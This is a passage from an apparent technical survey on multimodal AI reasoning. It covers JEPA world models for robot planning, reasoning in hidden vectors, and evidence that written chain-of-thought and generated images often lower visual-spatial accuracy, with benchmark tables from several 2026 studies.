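where z is the encoded camera picture and s is the position of the arm. It starts with 800 random sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and keeps the few that end closest to the goal. It draws 800 more from around those and repeats the process ten times. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

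The repeated planning matters because the predictions are rough. In one test, the goal was about 10 cm to one side, and the model's best-scoring action pointed in the right direction but covered only about half the distance.

V-JEPA 2's hidden state contains more numbers than the picture it comes from, though people often call such states compact. Each frame has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 196,608 numbers, while the hidden state is a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, or 360,448. The advantage has to come from which differences between scenes the state emphasises, and from speed. The predictor needs only one pass through its network, while a typical video generator needs many to clean up a noisy picture.

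### Results with robot arms

Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator they had fine-tuned on the same kind of robot data. Both models planned with the same search method on one graphics card, and each score comes from ten attempts.

| | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to choose one action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Possible actions tried | 800 | 8,000 |
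| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 0% | 50% |

*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, describes this as a 15-fold speed advantage. The advantage is 150-fold per action tried. Part of V-JEPA 2's better success rate may therefore come from searching ten times as many actions, and the table doesn't show whether its predictions were also more accurate. For pick-and-place, the researchers also gave the robot two extra images of intermediate goals, and they tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

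In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) removed the intermediate pictures and gave a real robot arm only a picture of the final state. They trained JEPA predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. For comparison, they also ran two models that map a camera picture and a written instruction directly to actions.

| Success (%) | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
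|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67 | 50 | 27 |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| π0.5 (written instruction) | 5 | 0 | 53 |
| π0-FAST (written instruction) | 22 | 12 | 40 |

Zholus and colleagues point out that the comparison is loose. They suspect that π0.5 fails at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its robot training data, a problem that doesn't arise for a model given its goals as pictures. On pick-and-place, the longest task, π0.5 did about twice as well as the largest JEPA.

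They were mainly interested in how prediction error falls as training computation increases. The error L followed L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C), where C is the training computation, E is an error that no amount of computation removes, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the two larger models well.

In a simulated kitchen, simpler skills needed less training. Moving the arm to a position took about 10²⁰ training operations, reaching around an obstacle started to work at about 10²¹, and pushing an object towards a target started to work at about 10²². But the fitted curve suggests that the models are close to the limit of what their present data allows, so a bigger model alone may not do much better.

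*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trained one model both to predict hidden states and to propose actions, so that the planner's search starts from sensible guesses. Average success rose from 28.6% with earlier JEPAs to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of contact between objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks.

*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) replaced the distance to the goal with a score derived from likelihood. After fine-tuning on 200 recordings from a real robot arm, the method succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts at five tasks on that arm, compared with 60 using the usual distance. With a typed instruction instead of a goal picture, it succeeded in 94.

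The last figure counts slightly against the view that language is the problem. A goal picture shows where everything should end up, including things that don't matter, while "open the drawer" mentions only the drawer. Hidden states may be good for predicting what an action will do even if words are still better for stating a goal.

### Hidden vectors in place of written steps

JEPAs are separate from language models, but a language model can also reason in hidden states. At each step of latent reasoning, the model feeds the vector (a list of numbers) from its last layer back in as input, instead of using it to choose a word as it normally would. After a few such steps, it writes its answer.

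A hidden vector can hold much more information than a written token. A token carries at most about 17 bits, while one vector in the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B has 2,560 numbers, which take up 40,960 bits at 16 bits each. A model may use only part of that capacity.

In *Modality-Agnostic Latent Thinking*, Ray, Abdelkader and colleagues used a variant called Mull-Tokens. They add identical placeholder tokens after the question, and the model uses the hidden states at those positions as scratch space. The model first trains on worked solutions that mix text and pictures, learning to make the hidden state at each placeholder predict the next word of the solution or match the encoding of the next picture. The next stage of training removes the worked steps, keeps 20 placeholders, and rewards only the right answer.

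Ray and colleagues compared this with other ways of fine-tuning the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows the average result over four sets of spatial questions, and the results for two kinds of question from one of those sets.

| Accuracy (%) | Average | Jigsaw puzzles | Which point is closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 44.3 | 58.7 | 61.3 |
| Trained to answer directly | 50.9 | 58.7 | 87.1 |
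| Trained to reason in text | 48.9 | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| Text mixed with hidden vectors for pictures | 50.5 | 68.7 | 69.4 |
| Mull-Tokens | 53.9 | 74.0 | 83.1 |

Reasoning in text made the model worse on average than answering immediately, though it also achieved most of the improvement on jigsaws. Every form of reasoning did worse than no reasoning at judging which point is closer. The interleaved model produced hidden vectors trained to resemble encoded pictures instead of drawing pictures, so its score is not evidence about generated images.

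The extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Without the first stage of training, the placeholders did worse than direct answers on all four sets. A first stage with text-only solutions put the average about one point above direct answers, and adding pictures widened the gap to three points. Most of the benefit of pictures came from one set of questions, about the effects of actions and movement, where accuracy rose from 71.3% to 77.7%. On a harder set of questions about several photographs, Mull-Tokens scored 29.0% and direct answers 28.8%.

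Ray and colleagues also tried feeding vectors back one at a time, but this worked less well than the placeholders because errors built up along the chain. Like Wu and colleagues, they used a small model with weak written reasoning, so the comparison with text may look different for a stronger model.

In *Spatial Latent Reasoning for Embodied Reference Understanding*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did feed vectors back into the model, but only five. The model is given a photograph of a hand pointing at something and has to draw a box around the object. The researchers trained the first vector to encode where the fingertip is and which way it points, and the other four to resemble the image features of the correct object.

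Each box's score was the area it shared with the correct box, divided by the total area the two covered. People averaged 0.805.

| Average overlap | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to answer directly | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| Written chain of thought | 0.575 | 0.701 |
| Written geometric reasoning (PointVG-R) | 0.670 | not tested |
| Five hidden vectors | 0.713 | 0.744 |

PointVG-R is the fairest comparison because it also reasons explicitly about where the finger points, and it closes most of the gap between direct answers and hidden vectors. When several similar objects were in view, written reasoning scored higher than hidden vectors on Qwen3-VL-8B, with an average overlap of 0.353 compared with 0.315.

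Li and colleagues cite another team's finding that short reasoning tied to the image can work better than long written chains, but say this does not establish "that text is universally inadequate or that continuous states are necessary". The same caution applies to their own result, because their vectors were trained with extra labels for the finger and the object. A model that wrote down the fingertip's coordinates and direction might have gained much of the same advantage.

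### Causes and rare outcomes

Hu and Shu doubt how well hidden states capture causes and effects, and the question is still unresolved. In a written layout, "blue is on red" is a separate statement, and a program can use it to rule out lifting red. In a hidden state, the same fact may be spread over thousands of numbers. Training rewards accurate prediction, and a network can sometimes predict accurately using patterns that fail in a new scene. V-JEPA 2, for example, had to infer from the picture which way "forward" was for the robot. When the robot's base was out of view, the model often couldn't do this, and its predictions went wrong.

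Some theory supports reasoning in hidden states. *GURU* (2026), a paper on an AI system for running critical equipment, describes recent proofs that one kind of JEPA recovers the true variables of the system it observes. The proofs assume that the rules of change stay the same over time and that randomness is simply added to the outcome. A pendulum nudged by draughts may fit these assumptions fairly well, but a glass that either stays upright or smashes on the floor does not.

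The glass example also shows a gap in LeCun's argument. He wants the model to discard what it can't predict, but whether the glass falls is both hard to predict and important. RoboJEPA computes a single next state, so if two outcomes are equally likely, it may predict something between them, much like the faint double ball. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a version of JEPA that predicts a spread of possible futures, but researchers have studied it only in theory and in toy experiments.

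*GURU* makes the JEPA one of several components in a system for uses such as spacecraft and reactors. Symbolic rules check its plans, and the system refuses to act when a situation is too unlike its training data. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) also argues for robots that combine a JEPA with symbolic methods.

### Reading what the model does not write

A person can spot a mistake in written reasoning, as when BAGEL wrote in one paper-folding solution that a reflected triangle points down, but can't read the reasoning in twenty placeholder tokens. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having the model write an explanation after the placeholders. With these explanations, average accuracy was 51.1%, higher than with text reasoning alone but lower than with placeholders alone. The researchers had no reliable way to judge the explanations, which may not describe what the hidden states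 computed because they are written afterwards.

A probe like the one Wu and colleagues used for the maze coordinates can recover a particular fact, but only if someone knows to look for it. Zholus and colleagues trained a separate generator to turn RoboJEPA's predictions into video. The video makes the model's mistakes easy to see, but the generator has to invent three of every four frames, so a viewer can't be sure which details the prediction contained.

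Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, do this without training a decoder. Their method, V-Lens, uses a unified model's own image generator. It takes the hidden state at one word, adjusts its scale, and puts it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The model draws whatever the state represents. When asked which continent the biggest land animal lives on, the models answered "Africa" without writing "elephant", but the hidden state at "animal" produced a picture of an elephant.

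In a small set of such questions, V-Lens revealed the unnamed object at least two thirds of the time in each of five models. On new questions for three of the models, the rate was 33%. V-Lens could also show something unrelated to the text. When one model was asked to think about a bicycle while copying out a sentence, V-Lens decoded its hidden state at the word "the" as a bicycle. So a written record can be incomplete even when a model reasons in words.

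Braun and colleagues then trained models to draw these pictures correctly. They tested one model, Show-o2, on what happened to objects in short stories, such as bread left in a toaster. Its accuracy rose from 36% to 50%, though it had trained only on the pictures, not on the answers. In a second model, HunyuanImage-3.0, accuracy rose from 40% to 51%, but training on pictures of the wrong outcome also raised it to 48%, so much of that gain probably had little to do with what the pictures showed.

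V-Lens is still much less useful than a written chain of thought for checking a model's reasoning. It shows one object from one word, which would reveal little about where ten blocks are on a table. Braun and colleagues also warn that the hidden state may contain a concept that doesn't appear in the picture, so a person who sees no bicycle can't conclude that the hidden state doesn't represent one.

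## Does describing a scene in words lose what the model saw?

Ray and colleagues found that their model was worse at judging which of two points in a picture is closer when they trained it to reason in text first than when they trained it to answer directly. This is odd, because the model had access to the picture in both cases.

Describing a scene in words may lose what the model saw because the sentences leave out an important detail or state it wrongly, or because the extra text weakens the influence of the picture. A more accurate sentence would be enough if the model wrote the wrong words, but the model needs another medium if words can't express what it saw.

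### Thirteen sets of spatial questions

*Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) measures how common the problem is by testing 17 models on multiple-choice questions from 13 benchmarks, which cover positions in single photographs, depth, matching several views of a scene, and motion. Each model answered once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt to write out its thinking first.

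The paper reports that step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy by an average of 3%. The scores it lists for eight general-purpose models imply a slightly smaller loss of about 2.1 points, or 2.5 without GPT-4o, which gained half a point. The effect varied considerably between benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 83.8% to 76.1% on a set of questions about depth and distance, but rose from 55.4% to 57.1% on a set about three-dimensional scenes.

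Eight of the other models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that various teams had trained further to reason about images. The table shows their average accuracy over the 13 benchmarks and their scores on a test with a blank picture.

| Accuracy (%) | Real pictures, direct answer | Real pictures, step by step | Blank picture, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base model) | 62.7 | 59.7 | 43.4 |
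| Vision-G1 | 62.9 | 63.3 | 25.3 |
| ThinkLite | 62.7 | 62.6 | 36.0 |
| GThinker | 39.4 | 62.5 | 5.6 |
| TreeVGR | 62.6 | 61.1 | 11.4 |
| VL-Rethinker | 62.2 | 61.0 | 47.7 |
| ViGoRL | 62.5 | 60.7 | 31.0 |
| Vision-R1 | 59.6 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| R1-Onevision | 47.8 | 46.9 | 11.2 |

With their reasoning switched on, seven of the eight models scored below the 62.7% that the base model got by answering directly, though ThinkLite and GThinker fell short by less than 0.2 points. Six of the eight beat the base model when it also reasoned step by step. So the extra training usually improved the written reasoning, but not enough to make it better than answering directly. GThinker scored 39.4% with the plain prompt because it often responded with an endless string of line breaks.

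### The blank picture

Kancheti and colleagues then replaced every picture with a plain grey one. The base model got 38.6% of the questions right, about what random guessing would get (38.8%). Seven of the eight reasoning models scored between 41% and 44.5%, so they could sometimes guess the answer from the wording of the question.

The next test kept the grey picture but added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was always correct. The base model chose it 76.4% of the time when it answered directly and 43.4% when it reasoned first. GThinker chose it 5.6% of the time. In one case, ViGoRL was asked where a cave was in relation to some trees. It wrote that the cave entrance seemed to be at the bottom of the blank picture, gave coordinates for it, and answered "below", which is where caves usually are relative to trees.

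Some of this may come from the models following instructions. ViGoRL's prompt included an instruction to select the most relevant option if the correct answer was unclear, and these models trained on questions that nearly always had a right answer among the options. The comparison within the base model is harder to explain this way, since the same model gave up far less often when it wrote its reasoning first. However, inventing a scene when there is nothing to see is different from misdescribing a real one, and misdescription matters more for the present question.

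Writing out the steps hardly changed the scores of the five OpenAI models in the study. It raised GPT-4o's average by 0.5 points, GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.4 and GPT-5-mini's by 0.1, and lowered GPT-5's by 0.7 and GPT-5-nano's by 1.2. Kancheti and colleagues suggest that brevity helped, because GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters per answer, compared with about 3,600 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

That comparison is weak evidence, because OpenAI's recent models can reason before they reply, whatever the prompt asks for. The model may have written more than the 350 characters, and it may have reasoned before giving its "direct" answers.

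### Two pictures with opposite answers

You can't tell from a benchmark score where the written steps go wrong. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) investigated this with pairs of pictures that show two overlapping shapes in the same layout but differ in which shape is in front. If the question is whether the hexagon is in front, the right answer is "Yes" for one picture and "No" for the other, so a model that ignores the pictures gets exactly one of them right. The evidence is where the two outlines meet, because the front shape's edge continues unbroken there and the other shape's edge stops.

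To get a direct answer, Zhang's program added "Answer: (" straight after the question and checked which option letter the model assigned the higher probability. For a step-by-step answer, the model wrote up to 512 tokens of reasoning before the program did the same. The study covered 15 open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters and ran the full set of tests on seven of the smaller ones.

In one of its examples, Qwen3-VL-8B answered a question about a hexagon in two pictures. When the model answered directly, its answer changed with the picture, as it should have. When it reasoned first, it wrote that the hexagon was "on top" in both pictures and answered "Yes" to both. The model could evidently tell the pictures apart, but its written description was true of only one.

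### Length, format and forgetting

A model might answer worse after describing a scene because any extra text between the question and the answer disturbs it, whatever that text says. It might also lose track of a picture it saw hundreds of tokens earlier.

To test the effect of length, Zhang replaced the reasoning with a text about the history of paper making that had the same number of tokens. When this text came in the same turn as the answer, accuracy fell by as much as 9.3 points, because the text shifted the models' preference for one option letter over another. When the program ended the model's turn after the text and asked for the answer in a new one, all eight models stayed within 2.3 points of their scores when answering directly. Real reasoning lowered accuracy significantly in six of the eight, by between 1.4 and 9.2 points.

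Zhang tested whether forgetting caused the harm by showing the picture again after the reasoning, repeating the question, or doing both. Either one alone recovered at most 0.8 points, and both together recovered at most 1.5, so the harm came from what the models wrote.

### A false sentence

Zhang next measured the probability of the right answer after each sentence of the reasoning. On questions that a model got right when answering directly but wrong after writing out its reasoning, this probability typically stayed around 0.73 until a single sentence pushed it below 0.5 for good. Some sentence has to do this whenever the final answer is wrong, but in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, the sentence that did it stated a spatial relation.

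Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra then checked these sentences against the pictures. On one set of scenes, they judged that 88.0% of the sentences contradicted the picture, compared with 9.4% of similar sentences from reasoning that had led to a right answer. Zhang also checked 24 sentences by hand and agreed with the two models on 23 of them.

Across three sets of drawn scenes, the seven models gave 3,014 wrong answers after reasoning in writing to questions they had got right when answering directly. In 57% of these cases, the last relation the model wrote before its conclusion was false. In 24%, that relation was true but the model still chose the wrong option, and in 20% the reasoning stated no relation. About 70% of the false relations matched the relation the question had asked about, as in the hexagon example.

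The hidden states often still contained the right answer. At the word where a model wrote the relation, a probe could recover the true depth order with 88% to 93% accuracy in three models, even when the written relation was false. Part of this accuracy comes from the text alone, because a probe trained on the same text with a grey picture reached 69% to 78%. The models also may not be able to use the information. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the most accurate probe of the three, but its direct answers on these scenes were right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. These results give some support for reasoning in hidden states, but only for the claim that hidden states can contain more than the model writes.

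Having models describe the scene before they saw the question did not help either. Zhang asked two models to list each object, its position and size, and which objects overlapped, and then asked the question. Accuracy fell by 14.9 points for Molmo-7B-D and 7.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

People can also become worse at recognising something after describing it, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories* (Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, 1990), people who described a bank robber they had seen on video were 25% worse at identifying the robber in a line-up than people who had listed US states and capitals. *Registered Replication Report* (Simons, Alogna and colleagues, 2014) found a smaller effect. People were 4% less likely to pick out the robber if they wrote the description straight after the video, and 16% less likely if they wrote it 20 minutes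 later.

### An answer that follows the sentence

A model that has written "the hexagon is on top" and then answers "Yes" is at least being consistent. The more serious question is whether the picture still has any influence once the sentence is there. Zhang tested this by keeping a model's own reasoning, cutting off its conclusion, and swapping the picture for its twin. The image effect is

P(answer is right for the first picture | first picture) − P(same answer | twin)

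expressed in points. If a model answers "Yes" 90% of the time with the first picture and 20% of the time with the twin, and "Yes" is right for the first, the effect is 70 points. It is 100 if the answer always follows the picture and 0 if the picture makes no difference. For direct answers over whole pairs, it equals twice the accuracy minus 100, so a model that is right 88% of the time has an effect of about 76.

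Zhang also ran the test on 151 photographs with questions about left and right, using the mirror image as the twin.

| Image effect (points) | Shapes, direct | Shapes, own text kept | Photographs, direct | Photographs, own text kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 48.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.0 | 3.9 | 77.5 | 0.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.8 | 5.0 | 82.8 | 3.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 26.8 | 4.4 | 55.6 | 1.3 |
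| Molmo-7B-D | 76.5 | 8.9 | 55.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.3 | 8.4 | 86.1 | 1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 13.3 | 2.0 | 81.5 | 10.6 |

With the shapes, the image effect was between 2 and 9 points after writing, compared with up to 77 before. Several models barely used the picture of the shapes even before writing, so their image effect had little room to fall. The photographs are stronger evidence, because every model used them when answering directly and almost none did after writing. In the 125 cases where a model wrote a false relation about a photograph, the photograph never led it to correct the answer.

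The size of the drop depends on how much of the conclusion is cut off. For Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model, the effect with shapes fell from 92.8 to 0.1 under the main rule, but to 14.1 or 24.2 under two stricter rules. Even 24.2 is far below the effect for direct answers.

### A true sentence and the wrong option

In the 24% of losses where the written relation was true, the model usually drew the wrong answer from it. When the written relation was true, models answered wrongly on 2.4% of questions that repeated it in the same form and 29.5% of questions that put it the other way round. For example, a model could write "F is in front of K" and then answer "No" when asked whether K is behind F.

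Molmo-7B-D had the most trouble. Given the true sentence "F is in front of K", it answered "Is F in front of K?" correctly 99.0% of the time, but "Is K behind F?" only 17.1% of the time. Mistakes of this kind account for 61% of the answers it lost by writing. They are failures of simple inference, not of seeing, and would presumably occur in a text-only problem too.

### When writing helps

The answer mostly follows the written relation, so writing should help whenever that relation is more accurate than the direct answer, and this does happen. Four of the seven models relied on a shortcut when answering directly, naming the lower shape as the closer one in 85% to 96% of cases. Writing weakened the shortcut in all 13 models that Zhang tested for it. The table's first row comes from scenes where the front shape was always larger, and the other rows come from scenes where neither size nor height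 revealed the answer.

| Accuracy (%) | Direct answer | Written relation | Answer after writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, front shape larger | 82.1 | 61.5 | 61.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.7 | 76.9 | 68.4 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 88.2 | 93.0 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96.3 | 90.6 | 90.3 |

InternVL3-8B and Molmo-7B-D both wrote relations that were more accurate than their direct answers. Writing the relation first raised InternVL3-8B's score, but Molmo-7B-D lost about 18 points in turning the relation into an answer, which left it 13 points below its direct score. Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell because it wrote false relations, which suggests that making models bigger doesn't remove the problem by itself.

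On 767 ordinary benchmark questions, writing changed the seven models' accuracy by between −3.1 and +1.3 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Small net changes like these can result from larger gains and losses that mostly cancel out. On a bigger set of 2,850 questions, writing turned 421 of Molmo-7B-D's right answers wrong and 373 of its wrong answers right, for a net loss of 1.7 points. The average loss of two or three points that Kancheti and colleagues found may also combine larger gains and losses, so it does not show that using words causes a small, steady loss.

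### Frontier models

Zhang also tested six closed models, and writing did not make them less accurate. Five of the six got at least 99% of the ordinary pairs right, so Zhang made harder ones with thin overlaps, low contrast, blur and extra shapes. When the models answered directly, their accuracy on the harder pairs ranged from 60% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 97% for Gemini 4 Argon. Step-by-step reasoning did not significantly lower any model's ability to tell the two depth orders apart, and the relations the models wrote down were about as accurate as their direct answers.

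They responded differently when the picture contradicted their text. The first column shows the image effect when a model could write new reasoning for each picture, and the second shows it when Zhang kept the model's earlier text and swapped the picture.

| Image effect on harder pairs (points) | New text for each picture | Earlier text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.0 | 90.0 |
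| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.7 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 58.0 | 1.3 |
| HY4 | 44.0 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.3 | 2.7 |

The top three models followed the new picture, and the bottom three followed their old text. But Zhang had queried the bottom three with reasoning turned off, while Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned before every answer to a swapped picture and GPT-6 Astra before nearly every one. This isn't reported for Gemini 4 Argon. So the difference may come from reasoning again before answering, rather than from anything special about the top three models.

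On 17 of the 150 harder questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had written a false relation about the original picture, and looking again usually didn't correct the mistake either. The model detected that the picture had changed, which is easier than detecting that it had misread the original.

Open models can learn to consult the image again. Zhang fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 5,040 examples made from drawn scenes, each with the model's own reasoning and an answer that depended only on the picture. With the earlier text kept, the image effect on mirrored photographs rose from 1.3 to 90.7, and the loss from step-by-step reasoning on the main set of questions fell from 3.0 points to 0.1. This is a promising first result but not yet a general remedy, because it comes from one model and the training included left-and-right questions with the same wording as the test.

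### Putting in the right sentence

To see what a correct description would do, Zhang took the first sentence that compared the two shapes, replaced it with a true one, and let the model continue from there. In a second version, Zhang replaced it with a neutral sentence about looking carefully at the shapes.

| Accuracy (%) | Direct answer | Own reasoning | Neutral sentence | True sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
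| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 69.4 | 54.4 | 57.9 | 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 95.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77.6 | 67.0 | 65.0 | 97.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65.1 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 100.0 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 91.2 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.1 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 98.4 |

The true sentence raised accuracy over direct answers by 14 to 35 points in five of the six models. Deleting the model's first claim had little effect because the model then wrote new errors at a similar rate. Zhang attributes Molmo-7B-D's lower score to the wording of the true sentence, which always used "in front of". In a related test on other scenes, using questions where writing had led the model to a wrong answer, the model answered 89.3% correctly with a true sentence containing "behind" and 55.9% with a neutral sentence.

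The models did very well when they had a correct sentence such as "The hexagon is in front." This is unsurprising because the sentence practically gives away the answer, and nobody has such a sentence available in a real scene. But the experiment rules out the idea that the relation gets lost because words can't state it, since that sentence states it completely. The errors came when the models wrote a false sentence and then answered from it.

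A more exact format also does not help if the model fills it in wrongly. When Zhang had models write a structured record with coordinates for each shape and a field stating which shape was in front, that field was right for only 50% to 73% of the twin pictures. GPT-5.2 showed the same weakness with the rotating cubes, where reading the picture was harder than reasoning about it.

Which of two shapes is in front is only one bit of information, though, and almost any description can include it. A model's description of an irregular leaf could be accurate and still leave out most of the outline. Neither study tested a case like that, so they don't show whether words lose too much when there is a lot to record.

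## Do generated images improve a model's answers?

Zhang found that a model that misdescribes a picture usually bases its answer on that description. A model that draws instead has to reason from its own drawing, which can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues, at Princeton and Meta, measured how often a drawing improves the answer when the model hasn't been trained to use one.

### A hint, a drawing and an answer

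In this set-up, a vision-language model reads the question and the picture, then writes a hint of one or two sentences describing an image that would make the question easier, such as a close-up of one panel of a chart. An image generator draws that image. The model then answers, given the original picture, the hint and the drawing. For comparison, the same model also answers without the hint or drawing.

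Yu and colleagues paired each of three open vision-language models with four image generators, and Gemini 3.0 Flash with Google's Nano-Banana. They tested these 13 pairs on ten tasks. Generating images lowered accuracy in 106 of the 130 comparisons, and across all 130, accuracy fell by an average of 3.7 points.

| Task | Average change over 13 pairs (points) |
|---|---|
| Visual search (small objects in large photographs) | −21.0 |
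| Problems designed for reasoning with drawings (Rover-TG) | −7.2 |
| Mathematics with figures (MathVista) | −5.3 |
| Questions for robots (ERQA) | −4.3 |
| Where things are in a scene (RoboSpatial) | −4.1 |
| Imagining other viewpoints (SAT) | −3.2 |
| Charts (ChartQAPro) | −2.4 |
| Visual puzzles (VisualPuzzles) | −1.3 |
| Visual logic (VisuLogic) | −0.8 |
| Whether an object would fit in a place (RoboSpatial) | +13.1 |

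Visual search accounts for more than half of the overall loss. The average loss is 1.7 points when visual search is excluded. A generator that redraws a photograph can easily lose the small object being searched for. In one case, it replaced a small blue stool with a large white one.

Gemini 3.0 Flash, the strongest of the four models without drawings, lost the most from drawing, at 6.9 points. When Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned at length, its loss from drawing grew from 2.1 to 5.4 points on charts and from 1.5 to 7.9 on the robot questions, and shrank only on mathematics, from 3.9 to 2.9. When the two Qwen models could choose whether to draw, they drew for 2–12% of questions and scored about as well as they had without drawing.

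The two unified models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro-7B, each carried out all three steps alone, and each lost accuracy on eight tasks. BAGEL gained 8.1 points on mathematics and 25.7 on judging whether an object would fit. Janus-Pro-7B lost more than 9 points on both of those tasks, but gained 1.3 on the puzzles and 2.0 on Rover-TG.

Yu and colleagues took 10 to 20 failures from each benchmark they sampled and labelled the step at fault. The hint was bad in 66% of them, the image in 28% and the final inference in 6%. On charts and visual search, the hint often described the right image, but the generator lost the detail. On spatial and mathematical questions, the model commonly requested a generic close-up that left out what it needed. The 6% probably understates how hard it is for a model to use an image, because failures caused by a bad hint don't show whether the model could have used the right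 image. The sample is also small, and the model may have got some of these questions wrong anyway.

### Keeping the hint the same

In the main comparison, the model both writes a hint and receives a drawing. Yu and colleagues separated the two effects by fixing the hint and changing only the extra image. On 191 visual-search questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 60.2% with the hint alone, 58.6% with the hint and a second copy of the original photograph, and 49.7% with the hint and a drawing by the generator FLUX.1-Kontext. Compared with the hint alone, the drawing turned 28 right answers into wrong ones and corrected 8, a loss of 10.47 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 16.8). Adding an image therefore did little harm in itself, and most of the loss came from the drawing's inaccuracy.

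The hint may also have lowered accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 81.6% on visual search when it answered directly and 60.2% with a hint and no drawing. But the two runs used different settings, and the same pair of models scored 69.6% with a drawing in the main experiment and 49.7% in this one. The size of any such effect is therefore unknown.

For 43 of the questions, the hint explicitly asked for a crop or a close-up, which a program can make by cutting the region out of the photograph and enlarging it. The model got 31 of the 43 right with the real crop and 22 with a close-up drawn by the generator. It got 30 right with no extra image, so even the real crop made almost no difference.

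Correct drawings helped a little on other tasks. When Qwen3-VL-8B received a reference image showing the right intermediate step, its accuracy rose by 2.5 points on jigsaws, 5.1 on mazes and 2.1 on multi-step questions. These gains are an estimate of what a perfect image generator would have added for this model, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them.

### Whether an object would fit

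Drawing raised accuracy on this task in 12 of the 13 pairs and lowered it in none. Yu and colleagues suggest that drawing helps because the questions concern a hypothetical scene, which a drawing can show with the object in place. Accuracy fell in 12 of the 13 pairs on questions from the same benchmark about the scene as it stands.

Other details fit this explanation less well. Models that started with higher scores gained less. Qwen3-VL-4B started at 45.7% and gained 23 points on average, Qwen3-VL-8B started at 61.6% and gained 13, GLM-4.6V Flash started at 66.7% and gained 7, and Gemini started at 76.2% and gained nothing. The questions are in effect yes-or-no, so 45.7% is no better than guessing, and a drawing might help just by disrupting a habit of giving one answer too often. When Yu and colleagues fixed the hint, the drawing added only 1.9 points on the 105 questions, with an interval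 from −5.7 to 8.6. In that run, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.0% with a drawing, about what it had scored by answering directly in the main experiment.

### Puzzles that take several steps

In *UniG2U-Bench*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) chose 3,000 questions that a drawing might help answer, such as geometry problems, mazes and questions about several photographs of a place. They tested more than 30 models, and seven unified models answered both directly and after drawing.

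| Accuracy (%), direct → after drawing | All questions | Spatial questions with several steps | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 35.8 → 36.1 | 26 → 25 | 2.1 → 28.1 |
| OmniGen2 | 32.0 → 31.9 | 22 → 29 | 4.3 → 4.6 |
| Show-o2 | 31.6 → 26.6 | 27 → 30 | 14.2 → 17.8 |
| OneCAT-3B | 31.2 → 28.8 | 32 → 39 | 8.4 → 7.4 |
| Ovis-U1 | 32.2 → 24.2 | 12 → 27 | 13.4 → 0.3 |
| ILLUME+ | 29.5 → 27.1 | 28 → 29 | 6.9 → 12.9 |
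| MIO | 20.7 → 19.0 | 21 → 32 | 0 → 0 |

Drawing lowered the overall scores of six of the seven models, but raised six models' scores on multi-step spatial questions. It also lowered GPT-4o's overall score from 39.0% to 35.4% when the model worked with a separate image generator. Wen and colleagues conclude that drawing helps when a model must track a changing state, because the picture serves as working memory.

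The maze results are weaker evidence for this than they look. On puzzles of this kind, the model alternates between drawing a state and choosing a move. Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, point out that the number of moves is taken from the answer, which gives the model the length of the shortest solution. They removed this information and had the model decide when to stop. On easy parking puzzles, where a model slides cars around to free one of them, Show-o2 fell from 56.6% to 0% and LLaDA2.0-Uni from 40% to 0%. On easy Sokoban puzzles, BAGEL fell from 13.3% to 0%. This objection applies less to the spatial questions, which are about photographs and have no moves to count.

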